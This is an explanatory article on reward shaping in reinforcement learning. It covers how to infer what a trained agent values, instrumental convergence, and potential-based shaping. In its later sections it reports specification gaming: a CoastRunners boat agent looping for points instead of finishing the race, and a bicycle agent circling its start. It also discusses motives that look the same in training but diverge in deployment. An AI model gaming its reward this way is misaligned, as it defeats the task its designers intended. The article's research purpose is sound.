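# Reward shaping and the problem of inferring what a trained agent values

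## Shaped rewards and what it means for an agent to value something

Reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. The designer starts with a *task reward*, which expresses what the program should achieve, such as 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. The designer then adds a *shaping reward* for useful events along the way, such as collecting gold, and trains the program on the sum of the two, the *shaped reward*. This often speeds up learning, but it makes the trained program's behavior harder to interpret. A program rewarded for gold throughout training will usually collect gold, and anyone who wants to predict how it will play a new game needs to know whether gold matters to it apart from winning. People tend to ask this as a question about what the program values, a word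 that can mean at least three different things here.

### How a reinforcement learner learns

Researchers call the learning program an *agent* and everything it interacts with its *environment*. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action, receives a number (the reward) and arrives in a new state. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions. In most of the systems discussed here, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights so that actions followed by more reward become more likely.

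"More reward" means more over the rest of the episode, an episode being one play of the game from start to finish. The quantity that counts is the *return*:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a reward of 1 counts for 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the quicker route scores higher. When γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

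The *value function* gives the expected return from each state if the agent keeps following its policy. Many systems train a separate component, the *critic*, to estimate it. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes an actor that selects the actions and a critic that supplies, at every step, the feedback that updates the actor. Roughly, when the outcome is better than the critic estimated, training makes the preceding action more likely. "Value" in this technical sense is a forecast of reward. It doesn't describe what the agent cares about, though the two are easy to confuse.

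### The coin game

In a simple game invented for illustration, a player walks through a maze with coins scattered in it. One coin buys a key at a kiosk, and the key opens the exit. Reaching the exit ends the episode and gives a reward of 1. Leftover coins add no reward. The task reward is *sparse* because it arrives at most once, at the end of the episode. A *dense* reward would arrive at many steps.

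One reason sparse reward slows learning is that the agent has to succeed by accident before it gets any feedback. Suppose an untrained agent, moving at random, has a 1 in 20 chance of finding a coin in the time allowed, then the same chance of finding the kiosk, and then of finding the exit. On average, one episode in 8,000 succeeds and the rest return zero reward.

When the agent does succeed, it must still work out which of its actions helped. This is the *credit assignment problem*. The agent receives a single number for a whole sequence of actions, which included picking up the coin and also walking into walls. The simplest training methods make every action in the winning sequence more likely, and distinguish the useful ones only by averaging over many more episodes. In a long game, one win may follow thousands of actions. The problem is hard even in tiny games. The textbook *Foundations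 of Computational Agents* describes one with only 250 states and four actions, in which one location repairs damage. Visiting it seems pointless until the agent has learnt that damage leads to lower reward, and the agent starts out with no concept of damage.

If the designer also gives a reward of 0.1 for each coin during training, then under the same assumptions one episode in 20 produces some feedback, and the feedback arrives on the step that earned it. Once the agent reliably picks up coins, it already has one when it starts searching for the kiosk. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to animal training, where a trainer rewards approximations to the finished trick. The extra reward can also change which policy is best, although *Policy Invariance Under Reward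 Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identified a form, potential-based shaping, that never does.

Suppose the coin is 5 steps from the start, and the exit is 20 steps from the start on a route that passes the coin and then the kiosk. With γ = 0.99, the return for this route is 0.99²⁰ = 0.818 under the task reward and 0.1 × 0.99⁵ + 0.99²⁰ = 0.913 under the shaped reward. Just after the agent picks up the coin, the exit is 15 steps away, so the state has a value of 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 under the task reward alone, which gives nothing for coins. A critic trained without the coin bonus would therefore still assign much higher values to states where the agent holds a coin than to similar states where it doesn't. High value estimates for coins are thus expected even from an agent that uses coins only to buy a key.

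### Ends and means

Philosophers call a goal *terminal* if an agent pursues it for its own sake and *instrumental* if the agent pursues it to reach something else. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares shaping to a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and tries to beat yesterday's time each day to stay motivated. Beating yesterday's time is an instrumental goal. It would become a terminal goal if the runner lost all interest in the marathon but still felt compelled to beat yesterday's time.

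In the coin game, coins are an instrumental goal for an agent that collects them to pay for the key, and a terminal goal for one that would keep collecting them even when it had the key and there was nothing left to buy. An agent may also collect coins out of something closer to habit, with no goal behind it. The designer meant the coins as a means, but nothing in the training records that intention. The 0.1 for a coin and the 1 for the exit are added together, and the learning algorithm receives only the sum.

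### Three things "values" can mean

The simplest definition of what an agent values is based on the *training reward*, so the agent values coins because training rewarded it for collecting them. Anyone with access to the code can check this. The definition also fits standard reinforcement learning theory, which defines an agent's goal as maximising accumulated reward.

Alex Turner, who publishes as TurnTrout, criticized this way of speaking in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues that reward is a signal that changes the network by strengthening whatever computations led to it, and that what those computations aim at is a separate question. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is always the one red object in the room, then training that selects for reward selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. He adds in a note that reward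 shaping is the most prominent counterexample to reading a reward function as a list of terminal preferences. That seems right, because a designer who gives a reward of 0.1 for a coin doesn't think a coin is worth a tenth as much as an escape.

Training favours policies that earn more reward, so it would favour a capable agent that predicted its reward and acted on the prediction over one that chased red objects, but only if chasing red objects failed to earn the most reward in some training episodes. In a later follow-up, TurnTrout still holds that reward is not by definition the agent's target, but he considers it more likely than he did in 2022 that some systems will pursue reward itself, because language models already have the concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins. An agent that learns the coin game from scratch does not start with that concept.

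What an agent values can also mean its *best-fitting reward*, the reward function that best predicts what it does, whatever reward it was trained on. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a way to measure how well a goal predicts behaviour. They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may credit a system with goals when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. In their example, a mouse finds cheese to its left or its right and walks towards it 80 per cent of the time. The hypothesis is that the mouse gets +1 for cheese and −1 for missing it. For each level of success the mouse could have, they work out the most random policy that achieves it, so that they assume as little as possible beyond the goal. They then take the policy that predicts the mouse best and compare it with guessing at even odds. The average log-probability of the mouse's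 moves is −0.50 under the best policy and −0.69 under guessing, so the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that never missed would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves, and so would a mouse that always fled from cheese, because the measure does not distinguish seeking cheese from avoiding it. For the coin game, one would run the same comparison on recorded play, with "1 for the exit" and "0.1 per coin" as rival hypotheses.

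The last meaning is a *represented goal*, something inside the network that stands for an outcome and steers the agent's choices towards it. This is close to how psychologists use the word. Abel and Ho distinguish goals from habits by how goals combine with knowledge. For example, someone who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching prevents it will start to stretch. The classic animal experiment uses the same principle. A rat learns to run to water in a maze, and then the experimenter moves the water. If the rat stops going to the old place after very little further training, researchers take that as evidence that it represented the water as a goal and had not merely learnt the route. Abel and Ho do not offer this as a strict definition, and it would be hard to turn into one, but it captures something the other two meanings leave out.

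### One agent, three answers

The three meanings can give different answers about the same agent. Suppose an agent trained on the shaped reward, in mazes with one coin each, learnt three responses. When it is holding neither a coin nor a key, it walks to the nearest coin. When it is holding a coin, it walks to the kiosk, and when it is holding a key, it walks to the exit door.

In mazes with several coins, this agent takes one, passes the others even when they are a step off its path, buys the key and leaves. It was trained with rewards for coins and exits, but the reward function that best fits its behavior rewards only exits, since a reward for coins would predict that it stops for the spare ones. The agent has no represented goal of the relevant kind, because its network contains three responses to present circumstances and nothing that represents leaving the maze as the outcome that the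 coin and key are for.

So far, the hypothesis that the agent values reaching the exit has predicted every move. But when the exit door is open from the start, the agent still fetches a coin, carries it to the kiosk and buys a key it does not need before leaving. An agent that represented getting out as its goal, and could recognise that the door was open, would walk straight through. The trip to the kiosk earns nothing under either the task reward or the shaped reward.

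An agent's behaviour in new situations depends on what its network computes there, so a claim about that behaviour requires an account of the goal the network represents or, if it represents none, of whatever mechanism plays that role. The reward that best fits the agent's behaviour is evidence about this, and the evidence gets stronger as that reward correctly predicts behaviour in more varied situations without being refitted. The training reward is weaker evidence, but investigators can use it to choose which hypotheses to test. The gap between these rewards and the represented goal is wider in capable agents. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with the wrong objective may behave well because good behaviour happens to serve that objective.

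### Goals as descriptions

Some researchers doubt that there are values in the network to find. Dennett uses the term *intentional stance* for treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) interprets this stance as a purely practical strategy that assumes nothing about the system's real nature. On this view, "the agent values coins" is only a useful summary of the agent's behaviour.

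The view has some mathematical support. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) shows that every system can be interpreted as having goals and beliefs, though possibly only trivially, and that several interpretations often fit the same system. The framework attributes goals and beliefs jointly, so if an agent in the coin game hoards coins after buying the key, it may want coins, or it could equally want the exit and "believe" that a second lock lies ahead.

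Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that goal-directedness is an objective property. They argue that measuring it shows how well a model fits a system. A mouse that runs to cheese may be after that particular piece, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and they argue that no general method can separate a goal from a slightly more specific one. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learnt. It did no better than chance. Their argument about the specificity of goals is harder to dismiss than this experiment, which is weak evidence about game-playing agents because sorting points into two classes doesn't involve pursuing an outcome over time.

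*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) replies that if we take Dennett's criterion seriously, finding it useful to ascribe agency to a system is good evidence that the system really is an agent.

Whether goals are real states or convenient summaries matters less than it might seem when judging a claim about a shaped agent. On either view, the agent at the open door refutes "it values reaching the exit" as a prediction. The sceptics do establish that "it values coins" is incomplete. A complete claim would include the alternative and the situations where the preference holds, such as "it values coins over a quicker exit in mazes where it already holds the key."

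## Why one behaviour fits several goals

The coin game's training mazes almost never force an agent to choose between a coin and a quicker exit. Each maze holds one coin, which buys the key that opens the door, so an agent whose only goal is to leave takes the same route as one that also values coins, and an observer can't tell them apart by watching them in training.

### Means, end or reflex

Suppose a trained agent picks up the coin in 95 per cent of its training mazes and then usually leaves. It may want the coin as a *means*, to buy the key, or as an *end*, whether or not the coin is useful. An agent that wants coins as an end can also want to reach the exit, and it loses no reward by spending the coin, because training rewarded picking it up and never keeping it. The collecting may instead be a *reflex*, in which seeing a coin triggers steps towards it and the agent anticipates nothing.

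The open exit door from the previous section would identify the agent that collects coins as a means, since only that agent would walk past the coin. A coin hidden behind a wall could distinguish an agent that wants coins from one that collects them by reflex, because the first might search for the coin while the second would need to see it before reacting. Real networks may also combine all three, for instance with a reflex for nearby coins and some planning for distant ones.

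The reward depends only on what the agent does, so it doesn't favour any of the three goals. An agent that skips the coin forfeits both the 0.1 and the 1, so training changes the weights until the agent rarely skips it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes the same point about much more capable systems. Some researchers expect powerful AI systems to pursue reward itself, others expect a bundle of context-dependent habits, and others an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Each group can argue that the motive it expects would produce behaviour that reinforcement learning selects for.

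The follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that systems with different motives can behave almost identically in training yet produce very different outcomes in deployment. It also acknowledges that the model leaves out how reflection and deliberation change a system's motives. This omission is serious for advanced systems but matters little for a maze-runner that never deliberates about its goals.

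### What a thousand training levels establish

Bayes' rule says how far evidence should change one's confidence in an explanation. Multiply the prior (the probability one gave the explanation beforehand) by the likelihood (the probability of the evidence if the explanation is true), then divide by the total for all the explanations. Take priors of 0.4 for means, 0.4 for end and 0.2 for reflex, and suppose each predicts that the agent collects the coin in 95 per cent of levels. If the agent collects it in 950 levels out of 1,000, the likelihood is the same under all three:

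L = 0.95⁹⁵⁰ × 0.05⁵⁰

P(means | record) = 0.4L / (0.4L + 0.4L + 0.2L) = 0.4

L is tiny, but it appears in every term and cancels, so the other two probabilities also stay at 0.4 and 0.2, and would do so even after a million levels. Someone who began at 0.8 for means would also stay there, so two analysts who started out disagreeing would have no reason to agree.

Training levels show very quickly that the agent collects coins reliably rather than wandering at random. If a reliable agent finds the coin in 95 per cent of levels and a random one in about 5 per cent, each collected coin multiplies the odds against random wandering by 0.95/0.05 = 19. Three in a row multiply them by 6,859.

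None of the three explanations specifies how skilful the agent is, so an analyst who may choose the error rate after seeing the record can make any of them predict 95 per cent. A difference in predicted rates would distinguish them only if there were independent grounds for those rates. If the reflex explanation were known to predict 94 per cent, for example, the same 1,000 levels would favour each of the others over it by a factor of about 2.6, and 10,000 levels in the same proportion would favour them by a factor of nearly 12,000. Levels in which the explanations predict plainly different actions avoid this problem, and the section on testing gives the calculation.

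### How people read a learning agent

People who watch a learning agent usually decide what its goal is. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2026) showed nine people videos of a simple agent learning to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole, and asked them to think aloud. They collected 264 statements, 23 of them about the agent's goals. One goal the observers inferred was to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although the reward contained nothing for safety. Avoiding holes helps the agent reach the exit, so the observers may have mistaken a means for a goal.

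In a second study, 34 people watched two simulated robots. One earned an extra point for each of two patches of dirt it cleaned on the way to an exit. The other pushed a box of medication across a table and earned shaping rewards based on distance, plus a reward of 1,000 for delivery. The observers said the robots had aims such as efficiency, speed and accuracy, and that the second robot wanted to place the box safely for the patient. As the robots improved, the observers almost stopped saying that the robots lacked knowledge, and they rated goals as more relevant to what they saw.

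The questionnaire asked what goals the robot had, after a briefing had described its objectives and rewards. The results therefore show how readily people supply goals when asked, but not whether they would infer the same goals unprompted. Hilpert and colleagues also did not test whether observers could tell a means from an end. Still, someone who reports that an agent "wants to win and gathers gold to do it" may be reporting an assumption they already held, rather than something they learned from its behaviour.

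### The confound runs both ways

Shaping can make an agent value something for its own sake that appears to be only a means to another goal. Suppose the 0.1 bonus has made the agent want coins. In mazes with one coin each, the agent takes every coin it collects straight to the kiosk, so an observer who knows the rules would think it wants coins only to spend them. The designer is especially likely to think so, because they added the bonus only to help the agent find the exit. The mistake becomes apparent when the agent makes detours for coins it can't use.

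Shaping also removes evidence of planning. If an agent trained on the exit reward alone has learnt nothing that connects coins with getting out, it should collect coins about as often as a random wanderer, in 5 per cent of levels. If it has learnt the connection, it should collect them in 95 per cent. Seeing it collect coins in a level therefore multiplies the odds that it has learnt the connection by 19. Once the coin bonus is added, an agent that has not learnt the connection also collects coins in 95 per cent of levels, because coins are now rewarded. The factor falls to 1, so collecting coins is no longer evidence that the agent has learnt the connection, though it may well have.

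Removing the bonus solves only part of the problem. Without it, the agent still tends to pick up coins before reaching the exit, so training can strengthen a reflex to collect coins even if the agent never represents the key as the reason. Reliable collecting by an agent trained without the bonus shows that coins help and that training reinforced collecting them, but we would need further evidence to show that the agent plans.

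### Game agents and instrumental convergence

This matters for claims about *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of many different goals to favour the same means. Resources and self-preservation are the standard examples. One formal measure, POWER, scores a state *s* by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function drawn at random from some distribution, V*(s) is the best return available from *s* under R, and E is the average over draws. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state. On a three-by-three grid, the centre scores higher than a corner because every square lies within two steps of the centre, while opposite corners are four steps apart. In the coin game, holding a coin should score higher than holding nothing if many of the possible goals lie beyond the locked door.

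If instrumental convergence is common, inferring an agent's goals is even harder. Most goals would lead an agent to gather resources, so seeing it do so is poor evidence for any particular goal.

Whether existing game agents are evidence of the tendency depends partly on how they were rewarded in training. In an online discussion, someone offered $100 for an example that was surprising, reproducible and natural, which excluded demonstrations built to prove the point. One participant thought examples must be plentiful, since one could take any game with resources or a currency and see whether a trained agent acquires them, and was confident that AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, would qualify. It may, but its resource gathering is evidence of convergence only if it had to learn what resources are good for, instead of being rewarded for gathering them. A later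 section describes AlphaStar's training rewards. The same doubt applies to OpenAI Five, the report's main case, which earned shaping reward for gold.

The prize went to a modified version of Stockfish, a chess engine. Stockfish searches through possible moves and scores the positions they lead to. At the time, it scored them with hand-written rules that gave points for things like keeping its bishops or connecting its rooks. About eight years before the discussion, a programmer had changed these rules to reward every step the king took up the board. He wanted fake games that would make the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which the king walks out early, look strong. With shallow search, the engine marched its king forward at once. With deep search, it mostly attacked the opponent until the king could advance safely, and moved the king only late in the game, which defeated his purpose.

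The example is better evidence than resource gathering in a trained agent because the objective is written in the code. As far as the programmer remembered, he had removed every scoring rule except those for the king's advance and checkmate. If so, captures earned nothing by themselves, and the engine could not have been attacking for its own sake. The attack was not a reflex either, since the same scoring rules produced it at one search depth and not at the other. The engine attacked because its search found that attacks led to higher-scoring positions. Nobody can make this argument about a trained network from its training reward alone, because the network need not contain that reward or use it when it acts.

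However, the example is flawed because the engine still scored checkmate as infinite. Any checkmate its search could find outweighed any number of king steps, and deeper search finds more checkmates. The engine may therefore have attacked simply to win the game. If so, the attacks were still a means to a goal, but the example does not show an odd goal leading to a familiar strategy.

Another participant suggested removing the checkmate score. The engine would still have a reason to avoid checkmate, since a captured king can't advance. The programmer agreed that this was the right next step. If the deep-searching engine still attacked first when only the king's advance earned points, the case for convergence would be much stronger. So far, the evidence was his recollection and a sample game, although he had made the code public so anyone could run the comparison.

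### Does training on a reward make an agent want it?

The three explanations leave out the possibility that the agent wants the reward itself and treats coins and exits alike as ways of getting it. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce such agents.

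Turner's argument builds on the point that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. If the robot never acted in order to get the button pressed, the press can't strengthen that motive. He adds that selection for something need not produce agents that pursue it. Evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced humans, who mostly pursue other things. Some learning algorithms have been proven to converge on the policy with the highest reward, but he points out that the proofs rely on conditions that real agents don't meet, because they can't try everything. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from the results of past actions without building a model of the environment for planning.

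*Two notions of a goal* (2025) distinguishes the success metric that guides learning from the target states that an agent acts to bring about. After training stops, the metric no longer changes the agent, but the agent keeps pursuing whatever targets it has.

On Turner's account, the bonus makes a reflex or a desire for coins more likely than training on the exit alone would, because the reward arrives at the pickup and strengthens whatever the agent was computing just before. The order of learning may add to this effect, since the agent earns coin rewards before it has ever reached the exit, and so responses to coins form first. A later plan organised around the exit has no advantage over these responses in one-coin mazes, where both lead to the same route and the same return of 0.913. This is a reason to assign a higher prior probability to a reflex or a desire for coins, though nobody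 has measured how much higher.

Some critics reply that a learning method without a planner can still train a network that pursues reward. Suppose only the left of two levers gives reward. A network with no input learns to pick the left lever, and it keeps doing so if its weights are then frozen and the reward moves to the right. A network with memory that receives its past rewards as input, and trains through many such swaps, can learn to change levers after a few failures, even with frozen weights. Such an agent, trained while the coin bonus came and went, could learn to stop collecting spare coins when they stopped earning reward. An agent that sees only the maze could not, because it would have no way to detect that the bonus had gone. Anyone with the code can check whether the network receives its own reward and whether that reward varied in training.

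Critics and Turner also disagree about programs that search while they play. Critics cite AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, which uses a trained network to help it look ahead through possible moves. They argue that with enough search, the result of the game corrects the network's errors, so the program will give up pieces whenever that makes a win more likely. Turner answers that most of AlphaZero's strength comes from the network's learnt estimates, which may track something that was only correlated with winning. Both sides could accept that more search makes a program less dependent on learnt preferences for things like captured pieces, if the search scores only the final result. If it also scored captures, the shaping would still affect the program's plans.

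An agent that predicts and pursues its reward has an advantage in training only where simply doing the task would earn less. Critics reply that such cases are common, because rewards rarely match the task perfectly. Defenders of Turner's view respond that training can only strengthen what an agent does. If a glitch gives a million points for 300 exact actions in a row, it will have no effect on an agent that never happens to perform the sequence.

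That response is much weaker for shaped rewards, because an agent comes across the mismatch in ordinary play. Suppose a maze has a spare coin two steps off the route. Fetching it adds four steps, so the agent reaches the exit at step 24 instead of step 20 and loses 0.99²⁰ − 0.99²⁴ = 0.032 of return. If it picks up the coin at step 12, it gains 0.1 × 0.99¹² = 0.089, which more than makes up for the loss. Training on such mazes would therefore push an agent that wanted only the exit towards collecting the spare coin. But an agent that wanted coins would make the same detour, as would one with a strong enough coin reflex, so the critics' argument gives no special support to a desire for reward. It does count against the means explanation, except in mazes where the bonus leaves the best route to the exit unchanged.

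## Checking whether the shaping changes the best policy

The spare coin two steps off the route showed how a bonus can make a detour increase the agent's total reward. Anyone who can read the training reward can look for such cases before watching the agent play. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected return. The check is whether every policy that is optimal under the shaped reward is also optimal under the task reward alone. If so, the shaped reward gives the agent no reason to make detours that lower its task return, and an agent that makes them anyway must have picked up the tendency in some other way.

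### Potential-based shaping

Ng and colleagues found a form of shaping that always passes this check. The designer chooses a *potential function* Φ (phi), which assigns a number to every state, usually a higher one for states closer to success. For each move from a state s to a state s′, the agent then receives the shaping reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a state of higher potential adds reward, and moving back subtracts roughly the same amount. The theorem is that the same policies are optimal with and without this shaping.

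The shortest proof adds up the rewards. Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, up to s_T. Its discounted shaping reward is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The same happens with every state in between, and the sum collapses, or *telescopes*, to

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so it has no control over Φ(s₀). The other term goes to zero if the episode never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. It is also zero if the episode ends in a state with zero potential. In either case, the shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the policies keep their order. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares this with potential energy in physics, where the energy needed to move between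 two places doesn't depend on the path.

The argument covers bad policies as well as good ones. If one policy scores 0.05 higher than another under the task reward, it also scores 0.05 higher under the shaped reward. A policy that is nearly optimal with the shaping is therefore nearly optimal without it.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, any change that is not potential-based makes a worse policy look best for some environment and some task reward. Ruling out such cases requires further assumptions about the environment. Jenner and colleagues strengthened this result by showing that knowing certain moves are impossible, such as walking through walls, is not enough to make any other form of added reward safe. Their result holds provided that the agent could be in a position to control which of the possible next states it reaches.

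The theorem concerns which shaping is safe in all environments. It doesn't prove that any other shaping corrupts the agent, as people sometimes think, because a bonus may still be harmless in a particular environment. The coin bonus of 0.1 is not potential-based, but it doesn't alter the best route in a maze where the only way out leads past the only coin. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) works out the full set of changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. The existence of such changes also limits how precisely anyone can recover a reward from behaviour.

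### Two states and a goal

A small numerical example shows the cancellation. An agent starts in state A and can only move to B. From B, it can go back to A or on to Goal, where the episode ends. Entering Goal gives a reward of 1, every other move gives 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The direct route takes two moves and has a discounted return of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

Now let the potentials be 0 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for Goal. Moving from A to B gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. Moving from B to Goal gives the task reward of 1 plus a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, for a total of 0.5. The return is 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9, the same as before, but half of it now comes from the first move, which helps a learner that has not yet found Goal. Moving back from B to A gives −0.5. An agent that moves between A and B forever gains nothing, because each round trip gives 0.45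 and then −0.5 one step later, which discounts to −0.45.

Suppose the designer keeps the reward of 0.45 for entering B but drops the charges for leaving it. This is how people usually write a bonus. The shuttling agent now collects 0.45 on every second move:

0.45 × (1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …) = 0.45 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.37

The direct route returns 0.45 + 0.9 = 1.35. The best policy under this reward never reaches Goal.

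| Route from A | Task reward only | Potential-based shaping | Flat bonus of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To B, then to Goal | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.35 |
| Between A and B forever | 0 | 0 | 2.37 |

A designer who wants to reward subgoals can still do so safely. Ng and colleagues tested a grid in which the agent has to pick up four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. Their potential was

Φ(s) = −((5 − n − 0.5) / 5) × t

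where n is the number of flags collected so far and t is an estimate of the number of steps that the direct trip to the goal would take. Each flag raises the potential by a fifth of t, so the agent gets its reward at the moment of the pickup, much as it would with an ordinary bonus. But the potential is an estimate of how much of the job remains, and the sum over a whole episode still depends only on where the agent starts and ends.

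### Adding up the rewards around a loop

The example suggests a test that doesn't require knowing how the designer came up with the reward. The test is to add up the shaping reward along a loop, a sequence of moves that returns the environment to exactly the state it started in. Without discounting, potential-based shaping always sums to zero around a loop, because the agent ends at the same potential where it began. If the sum is positive, the agent can collect it again by repeating the loop.

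With discounting, the sum for a loop of T steps from a state s is (γ^T − 1)Φ(s), which need not be zero. In the example, the loop from B to A and back gives −0.5 + 0.9 × 0.45 = −0.095. If B had a negative potential, the sum would be slightly positive and still harmless. A safer check is therefore to compare two complete routes from the same state, one that repeats the loop forever and one that finishes the task. Potential-based shaping adds the same total to both. The flat bonus adds 2.37 to the shuttle and 0.45 to the direct route. The difference of 1.92 is more than the 0.9 that the agent loses by never reaching Goal.

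A bonus can also fail the loop test without changing the best policy. For a flat bonus b, shuttling returns b/0.19 and the direct route returns b + 0.9, so shuttling is better only when b is above about 0.21. With a bonus of 0.1, shuttling returns 0.53 and the direct route returns 1. A loop that gives a net bonus is therefore a reason to compare the returns, which depend on the task reward, the discount factor and the length of the loop.

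In a classic case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and drive it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent gained reward whenever it headed towards the goal, and heading away cost it nothing. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Each circle therefore had a positive total reward.

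Toryn Klassen, in a 2016 lecture on the theorem of Ng and colleagues, illustrates the problem with a short row of states. Each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If each step in the right direction gets an extra 3, a step forward and a step back total (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1, so an agent that repeats this for long enough gets more reward than any agent that finishes. If the step back also gets an extra −3, the two steps total −2, the same as without shaping.

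The reward that the agent earned by circling can explain why it circled. Someone who saw only the circles might think that the agent had failed to learn how to steer towards the goal, or that it had some attachment to its starting point. The loop test also shows how to fix the reward. The penalty for driving away from the goal should equal the reward for driving towards it.

The other well-known loop comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent whose reward was the game's score. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but does not directly reward progress round the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on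 average 20 per cent more than human players.

Once the targets are back and the boat is in position, the game is in roughly the same state as before the lap, but the agent has gained reward for three targets and lost none. The reward therefore fails the loop test. The comparison of routes is also clear, since OpenAI reports that finishing the course in the normal way could not match the score from circling. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) treats the targets as shaping rewards that changed the optimal policy because they were not potential-based. That fits the designers' intention, since they wanted a boat that finished the race, but the agent had no reward for finishing to which the targets could have been added. It would be wrong to say that this boat came to prefer targets to winning, because winning contributed to its training reward only through the targets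 it hit on the way.

### The end of the episode

The coins in the coin game don't reappear. An agent that has taken one can't return the maze to its earlier state, so there is no loop over which to sum the shaping rewards. A spare coin can still make a four-step detour worthwhile because of how the episode ends.

The telescoped sum contains the term γ^T Φ(s_T), and the proof holds only if this term vanishes. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that shaping can change the best policy when it doesn't. In his example, an agent in a state with zero potential can move to either of two states, and both end the episode. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000. The second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With the shaping, the agent gets 1,000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second, so it prefers the first whenever γ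 is above 10/99, or about 0.1, and almost every discount factor in use is far higher than that.

His remedy is to set the potential to zero at whatever state the episode ends in. Cancelling the shaping reward only on the last move, as he had proposed in earlier work, doesn't help because the same difference in potential can occur one step earlier. The rule also covers episodes that end because time runs out. Any state may then be the last, and its potential must be zero when it is, but it can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

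The coin bonus can be fixed this way by setting the potential to 0.1 times the number of coins collected so far, and to zero at the exit. With γ = 0.99, each coin then adds 0.099 to the reward at pickup, subtracts 0.001 on each later step before the exit, and subtracts 0.1 when the agent leaves. Discounted, these sum to zero, whereas nothing later cancels the plain bonus. The agent still gets early encouragement to find a coin, but a spare coin no longer makes up for the 0.032 lost by taking the detour.

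The effect of a leftover potential depends on the episode's length and the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the factor γ^T is 0.82 after 20 steps and about 0.00004 after 1,000. Forgetting the rule may therefore do little harm in a long, discounted game, but it matters in a short game or when γ = 1.

Games with several learning players need a different guarantee, because the best policy for one player depends on what the others do. Grześ cites two proofs that potential-based shaping preserves the set of *Nash equilibria*, the combinations of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. He then applies his point about endings to a game in which two agents must coordinate. Its three outcomes give rewards of 10, 9 and −10, and the equilibria lead to 10 and 9. A non-zero potential at the end can create an equilibrium that the original game lacks. Even where the set stays the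 same, shaping may affect which equilibrium the agents settle into, so the guarantee is weaker than it is for a single agent.

### Potentials that change during training

Designers often adjust a shaping reward during training, and some methods learn the potential from data. These changes can leave the best policy unchanged. The sum of the shaping rewards still telescopes if the potential added when the agent arrives in a state equals the potential subtracted when it leaves, even if that state has a different potential on the next visit.

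This check is easy to get wrong. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method that turns arbitrary advice, such as "reward moves to the right", into a potential that depends on both state and action and that the agent learns alongside the task. They claimed that the optimal policy would not change if the potential started at zero. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed that the claim is false.

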